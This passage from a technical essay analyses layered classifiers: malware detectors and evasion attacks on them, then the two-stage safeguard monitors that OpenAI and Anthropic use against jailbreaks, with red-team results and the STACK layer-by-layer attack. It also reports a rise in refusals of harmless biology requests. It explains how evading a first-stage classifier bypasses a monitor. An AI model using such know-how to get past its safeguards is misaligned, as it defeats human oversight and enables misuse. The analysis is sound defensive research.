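For that test, Smutz and Stavrou used attacks that other researchers had developed against PDFrate. The first group, from the Mimicus framework, adds decoy material to malicious documents to make their features resemble those of harmless ones. The attackers always knew which features PDFrate uses. In some versions they also knew the training data, the type of classifier or both. Each version had 100 documents. The results below are for Contagio.

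| What the attacker knew besides the features | Cleared at a 50% threshold | Cleared with the third verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 2 |
| Type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Training data | 74 | 10 |
| Both | 95 | 33 |

Two further attacks, designed against a different type of classifier, each got 99 documents past the conventional threshold, but only 7 and 4 were still classified as harmless when the third verdict, "uncertain", was available. Nearly all the rest were classified as uncertain, because most trees no longer classified them as malicious but fewer than three-quarters classified them as harmless.

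An operator can widen or narrow the uncertain range. This table shows the University version's results against an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but not the secret training data.

| Scores treated as uncertain | Harmless documents undecided | Harmless documents flagged | Altered malware cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.150% | 84% |
| 40–60% | 0.147% | 0.103% | 31% |
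| 35–65% | 0.256% | 0.083% | 12% |
| 25–75% | 0.456% | 0.055% | 7% |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0.026% | 0% |

The third verdict appears to have little downside in these figures, but its effect depends on what happens to the undecided documents. If a mail server delivers them, the system in effect requires 75% of the trees to agree before it blocks anything. In the 25–75% row, 99 of the 100 altered documents would then get through. If the server blocks undecided documents, a quarter of the trees is enough to block one, and only 7 get through, but the false positive rate rises from 0.055% to about 0.51%. The third verdict therefore postpones the choice of k until something better than the forest can examine the document. Smutz and Stavrou recommend a different kind of analysis, such as running the file or asking a person to look at it.

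Undecided documents are also useful for training. The researchers took another 10,000 documents from the same network and found 200 that the Contagio version called uncertain or malicious. Adding just those 200, with correct labels, reduced the number of undecided harmless documents in the main test from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 reduced it to 182, so labelling 2% of the documents gave nearly all of the benefit. (The paper's conclusion puts the share of uncertain results at 0.2%, which is the figure for a retrained version, not for PDFrate as it stood.)

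### When all the trees are wrong together

The second group of attacks instead hides malicious content inside a harmless document and changes as little else as possible. The Contagio version labeled 200 of these 300 documents harmless, even though the third verdict was available. The University version labeled 81 of the 100 documents from one attack harmless, and none from the other two attacks.

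That attack places a complete malicious PDF in a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate doesn't decompress it, so none of the 202 features reflects the malicious content. Because all thousand trees receive the same misleading features, they tend to agree, and their level of agreement gives no warning. When the researchers extracted the hidden PDF and submitted it separately, at least 97% of the trees in both versions voted "malicious", so the weakness was in the features the trees shared. According to Smutz and Stavrou, real deployments usually unpack such documents first.

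In a further experiment, giving the voting classifiers different features made the group much harder to evade. The group consisted of 100 support vector machines, classifiers that each draw a single boundary between malicious and benign files. When every machine used all the features and only the training documents differed, the group classified all 200 documents from the two attacks designed against this type of classifier as benign. When each machine used a random 10% of the features, the group classified 191 of the 200 as malicious or uncertain.

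However, the result depended heavily on the share of features used. With 12.5% of the features instead of 10%, the group caught only 6 of the 200. With 5%, it caught almost all of them but also failed to clear 98 of 100 harmless documents. The 10% and 12.5% settings performed almost identically on ordinary files, so an operator who had tuned the group only on those files would have had little reason to prefer 10%.

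### New families of Android malware

The third verdict would create more work with Drebin, a detector for Android apps. Smutz and Stavrou replaced its original classifier with a random forest of similar accuracy. At the conventional threshold, the forest had a detection rate of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 1.06%. With the uncertain range of 25–75%, it cleared 3.2% of malicious apps, flagged 82% and left 15% undecided. It wrongly flagged only 0.35% of harmless apps but left about 4.5% undecided, ten times the share for the University version of PDFrate. At a million harmless apps a day, about 45,000 would need investigation.

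Smutz and Stavrou also tested 20 malware families by leaving each one out of the training data in turn. On average, the forest labelled 8.2% of the omitted family's samples malicious and 75.2% uncertain, while Drebin's original classifier flagged 50.6%. They describe the original as no better than a coin toss on such malware and call the forest a clear improvement.

The comparison is biased towards the forest, which flags nearly 5% of harmless apps or marks them as uncertain, while the original classifier flags about 1%. With a looser threshold, the original would also have caught more new malware, but the paper doesn't say how much more. If nobody investigates the uncertain apps, the forest is much worse than the original, since it gives a confident verdict on only 8.2% of the new malware. Still, the trees disagreed about most unfamiliar malware, including many samples that a forced yes-or-no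 verdict might have cleared. Two of the 20 families were exceptions, and for one of them the features couldn't distinguish the malware from ordinary apps at all.

### Malware altered to fool several detectors

The attacks on PDFrate were older than the defence, so nobody had designed them to produce agreement. *MultiEvasion* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who targets several detectors at once. The targets were three neural networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs: MalConv, which also appears in Echelon and SLIFER, and FireEyeNet and AvastNet, which come from security companies. The attacker knew every detail of the networks and could change or add only bytes that don't affect what the program does.

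Existing attacks aimed only at MalConv fooled it with up to 99.9% of 200 malicious programs, but fooled both MalConv and FireEyeNet with at most 5.6%. Most of the altered programs therefore made the two networks disagree, so a system that treated disagreement as suspicious could have caught them. The new method combines changes based on each network's weaknesses and keeps those that push both networks towards a benign verdict. It fooled both with 99.5% of the programs, so there was almost no disagreement to detect.

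Fooling all three networks was much harder, with success rates of 18.3% for one algorithm and 24.4% for a slower one. Liu and colleagues count an attack as a success only if every network labels the program benign, which is what an attacker needs under the OR rule. Their results also imply a minimum success rate under the other rules, because a program that fools MalConv and FireEyeNet already has two benign votes out of three.

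| Rule for the three networks | Networks the attacker must fool | Altered malware that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Any one | At least 99.5% |
| Majority | Any two | At least 99.5% |
| OR | All three | 18.3% or 24.4% |

Against this attacker, a majority vote among the three networks is no better than the AND rule. By contrast, for the ordinary malware in Bishop and colleagues' study, requiring two votes from three engines removed about four-fifths of the misses. A third detector protects against an attack on the other two only if its vote alone is enough to flag the file, or at least to send it for further examination.

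The figures for the OR rule may be optimistic in the long run. When the attacker could alter or add bytes amounting to 16% of the networks' input, only 2% of the programs fooled all three. Doubling the allowance raised this to 18.3%, and the researchers didn't test a larger one. But few real attackers have complete copies of every detector. It's also unclear how many false alarms the OR rule adds, because the paper reports the networks' accuracy but not their false positive rates.

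Adding a second detector that used the same evidence in a different form helped very little. The researchers paired MalConv with a network that converts a program's bytes into a greyscale picture and classifies the picture. The attack still fooled both detectors with 96.4% of the programs. Liu and colleagues expect a mixture of static and dynamic detectors to be more robust, since changes to unused bytes don't affect what a program does when it runs. They leave open whether an attacker could learn to fool both kinds at once.

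## Two-stage classifiers that guard language models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, like those for help making a biological weapon. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of writing a request that gets around this training, so the companies also run classifiers that examine conversations and can block an answer. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, these classifiers have the same problems with false alarms and computation as malware detectors.

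The usual solution is a fast classifier that examines all traffic and a slower one that examines only what the fast one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation and quickly rejected most negative examples.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

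OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares it with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see the content. The monitor runs on the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

The monitor combines both of the basic rules. Leaving out the tool calls, an attempt fails if

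model refuses OR (topic flag AND threat flag on the message) OR (topic flag AND threat flag on the answer)

OpenAI writes that an attacker would have to bypass the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection". That is true of the separate checks, but an attacker can get past the two tiers within a check by evading only the first. If the topic classifier doesn't label the content as biology, the reasoning model never receives it. Like Gmail's file-type model, the topic classifier can cause a miss without assessing whether something is harmful.

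### The recall of the two tiers

OpenAI publishes the recall, or detection rate, of each tier. The topic classifier detected 96.0% of biology-related conversations. The reasoning monitor detected 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

Multiplying the two gives a combined recall of 80.4%, but this is valid only under two conditions:

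- The topic classifier recognises dangerous biology as often as it recognises biology in general.
- The reasoning monitor detects the same share of the dangerous content it receives from the topic classifier as it did in its own test.

If both percentages applied to the same conversations, the combined recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8% however much the two tiers' misses overlapped, because the topic classifier misses so few. The larger problem is that the two percentages come from different tests. Attackers have a reason to hide that they are asking about biology, which ordinary users don't. If disguise made the topic classifier miss 30% of attacks, the two tiers together could catch at most 70% of them. But the monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of dangerous content that wasn't selected for its difficulty, so the true combined recall could be higher or lower than 80.4%.

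OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the combined recall of both tiers. By then the monitor covered cybersecurity as well as biology. The test examples were again difficult. The last column shows what the overall recall would be if the checks on the prompt and on the answer missed conversations independently.

| Subject | Check on the prompt | Check on the answer | Overall | Overall, if independent |
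|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If all the percentages refer to the same conversations, the monitor misses about four times as many as it would if its two checks missed attacks independently. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer catches less than one percentage point more than checking the answer alone. Both checks use the same kind of classifiers, so it isn't surprising that they tend to miss the same attacks.

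OpenAI also changed the first tier for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, adding classifiers that examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. Content goes to the reasoning monitor if any first-tier classifier flags it. This OR rule makes the first tier harder to evade but causes more false alarms, which the reasoning monitor can still reject.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

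Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, examined users' messages and the model's answers separately. They added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers found ways to make the message and the answer each look harmless when examined alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that examines the answer together with the message. This made evasion harder but took 50% more computation, so they added a first stage, a classifier that needs less computation.

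If examining an exchange with the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

cost = c + e

where c is the cost of the first stage and e is the share of traffic it escalates. In the first version, the first stage was a language model about a third of the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.43, and the first stage was responsible for 77% of it.

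The production version instead uses a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small classifier model needs about 8 billion. With c close to zero and e at 5.5%, the average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the first version's, which agrees with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

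| System | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

(The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which may be why it refused less traffic than the original.)

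The red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, could earn up to $35,000. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours of work on the production version, they found one serious jailbreak, which didn't work on all eight questions.

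Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four systems, but the jailbreak counts are small. If it were as weak as the oldest version, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the version with a small model in front, that chance would be 48%. The results are good evidence that the probe saved a lot of computation without a large loss of security, but they only weakly support the claim that it improved security.

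They also don't show how many attacks the benign exit lets through. In OBELISK, removing the exit usually made the pipeline harder to evade. Anthropic's single classifier and its first two-stage version had almost the same rate of serious jailbreaks, 0.0089 and 0.0088 per thousand attempts, which suggests that the exit did little harm. But the two-stage version also used a newer model in its second stage, which could have hidden any harm the exit did.

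In the production version, the final score for escalated exchanges is a weighted sum, not a strict AND, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the larger classifier. Strong evidence from the probe therefore still counts after escalation, whereas OBELISK discards its decision trees' score. If the probe's score is too low for escalation, the larger classifier doesn't affect the result.

The probe produces a new score after every token, so, as in the system that killed processes, a single wrong score could be enough to raise an alarm. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation. More attacks get through with no averaging or with very long averages.

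### Why the first stage can raise so many alarms

In a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives. If the probe refused everything it flagged, the refusal rate would be 5.5%, 110 times as high, and Anthropic could not use the same threshold.

When the probe wrongly flags an exchange, the usual result is one more run of the larger classifier. When it misses a dangerous exchange, the larger classifier never examines it. Suppose that p is the probability that an exchange is dangerous, q is the chance that the second stage would stop it if it were, L is the harm it would do, and k is the cost of the second examination, including the small risk of a wrong refusal. Escalation is worthwhile if

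p × q × L > k

If L is a million times k and q is 90%, the first stage should escalate any request with more than about a 1 in 900,000 chance of being dangerous. If it refused requests by itself, it would need much stronger evidence, because each false alarm would turn away a legitimate user.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds of their first two-stage version along these lines. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, which limits false alarms. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known red-team attacks, which limits misses. However, this first threshold depends on attacks that Anthropic has already seen. Echelon's lower bound had the same weakness.

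The average refusal rate may also hide a higher rate for certain users. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. This does little harm if the second stage clears them, but the second stage may wrongly flag the same requests. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and chemistry and all the wrong refusals fell there, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing up to 5% of those requests. Installers and administrators' tools face a similar problem, since several malware detectors flag them for the same reason.

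### First-stage settings in malware pipelines

| First stage | Can it block on its own? | Can it clear on its own? | Share sent onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propedeutica, 30–70% band | Yes | Yes, below 30% | 41% of test samples |
| OBELISK's decision trees, δ = 0.003 | Yes, from 99.7% | Yes, up to 0.3% | At most about 20% of test files |
| Echelon | Yes | No | Nearly all benign files |
| Classifier built into the processor | No | Depends on the design | 7% of benign programs |
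| OpenAI's topic classifier | No | Yes | Not published |
| Anthropic's small model | No | Yes | About 10% of traffic |
| Anthropic's probe | No | Yes | 5.5% of traffic |

The shares for Propedeutica and OBELISK come from test sets in which about half or more of the files were malicious, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. A better comparison is the share of harmless items that each first stage flags. Malware detectors that act alone usually have a target of 1% or 0.1%. Anthropic's first stages flag 5.5% to 10% of traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless. This is close to the 7% for the processor's classifier, which also selects items to examine rather than block. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, a probe on Google's Gemini similarly passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and the combination does better than the larger model alone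 at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Waiting for the second stage is also safer than in Propedeutica, where borderline processes keep running in the meantime. A language model's answer does no harm until somebody receives it. When one of GPT-5.6's activation classifiers detects a possible problem in a high-risk setting, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check and resumes if the content is harmless. A false alarm therefore delays the answer briefly.

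Attackers also can't test these classifiers privately. Their attempts go through OpenAI's servers, and the company bans accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous material. In one test of GPT-5, the safeguards blocked red-teamers once every four messages on average. This protection depends on attackers failing often enough to attract attention. If the first stage clears an attack, the second raises no alarm, although OpenAI separately scans conversations for misuse and could find the attack later.

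Evading the classifiers can make the model's answers worse, much as padding made malware run more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They don't find this reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

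### Attacks on the complete systems

Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the filters stop and how quickly skilled attackers can get past them. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. With the best jailbreak and blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, about as many as it completed without a jailbreak. With the same jailbreak and the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and none after OpenAI made further changes.

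The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they didn't appear to weaken the model's abilities. Its testers could see the reasoning monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say which tier these jailbreaks got past, so we can't tell whether the benign exit let them through.

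McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that attacks aimed at each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time against a test pipeline that an ordinary attack had never beaten. That pipeline blocked an exchange if any layer raised an alarm, so the result doesn't measure the AND rule, which blocks only if every layer raises one.

Software faults can also let harmful input pass as benign, as emulator failures did in SLIFER. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the systems around their classifiers could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

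### The filters in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company still used the two-tier design in September 2026, with the same topic classifiers and reasoning monitor. A flag from any first-tier classifier still escalated the content. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that both got past the safeguards and preserved the model's abilities.

The stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, so they don't show how much each contributed. They also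 can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is a share of all traffic rather than of biology questions.

There is less direct evidence about Anthropic's current settings. *Exstill*, from November 2026, lists the probe and larger classifier among the ways companies screen traffic "today", but it relies on Anthropic's earlier publication. That publication's measurements come from December 2025, when the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means it recorded verdicts without acting on them.

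On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in line with the pace of development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. According to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026), Anthropic wants to improve its testing and security so that bad actors can't easily misuse its new models.
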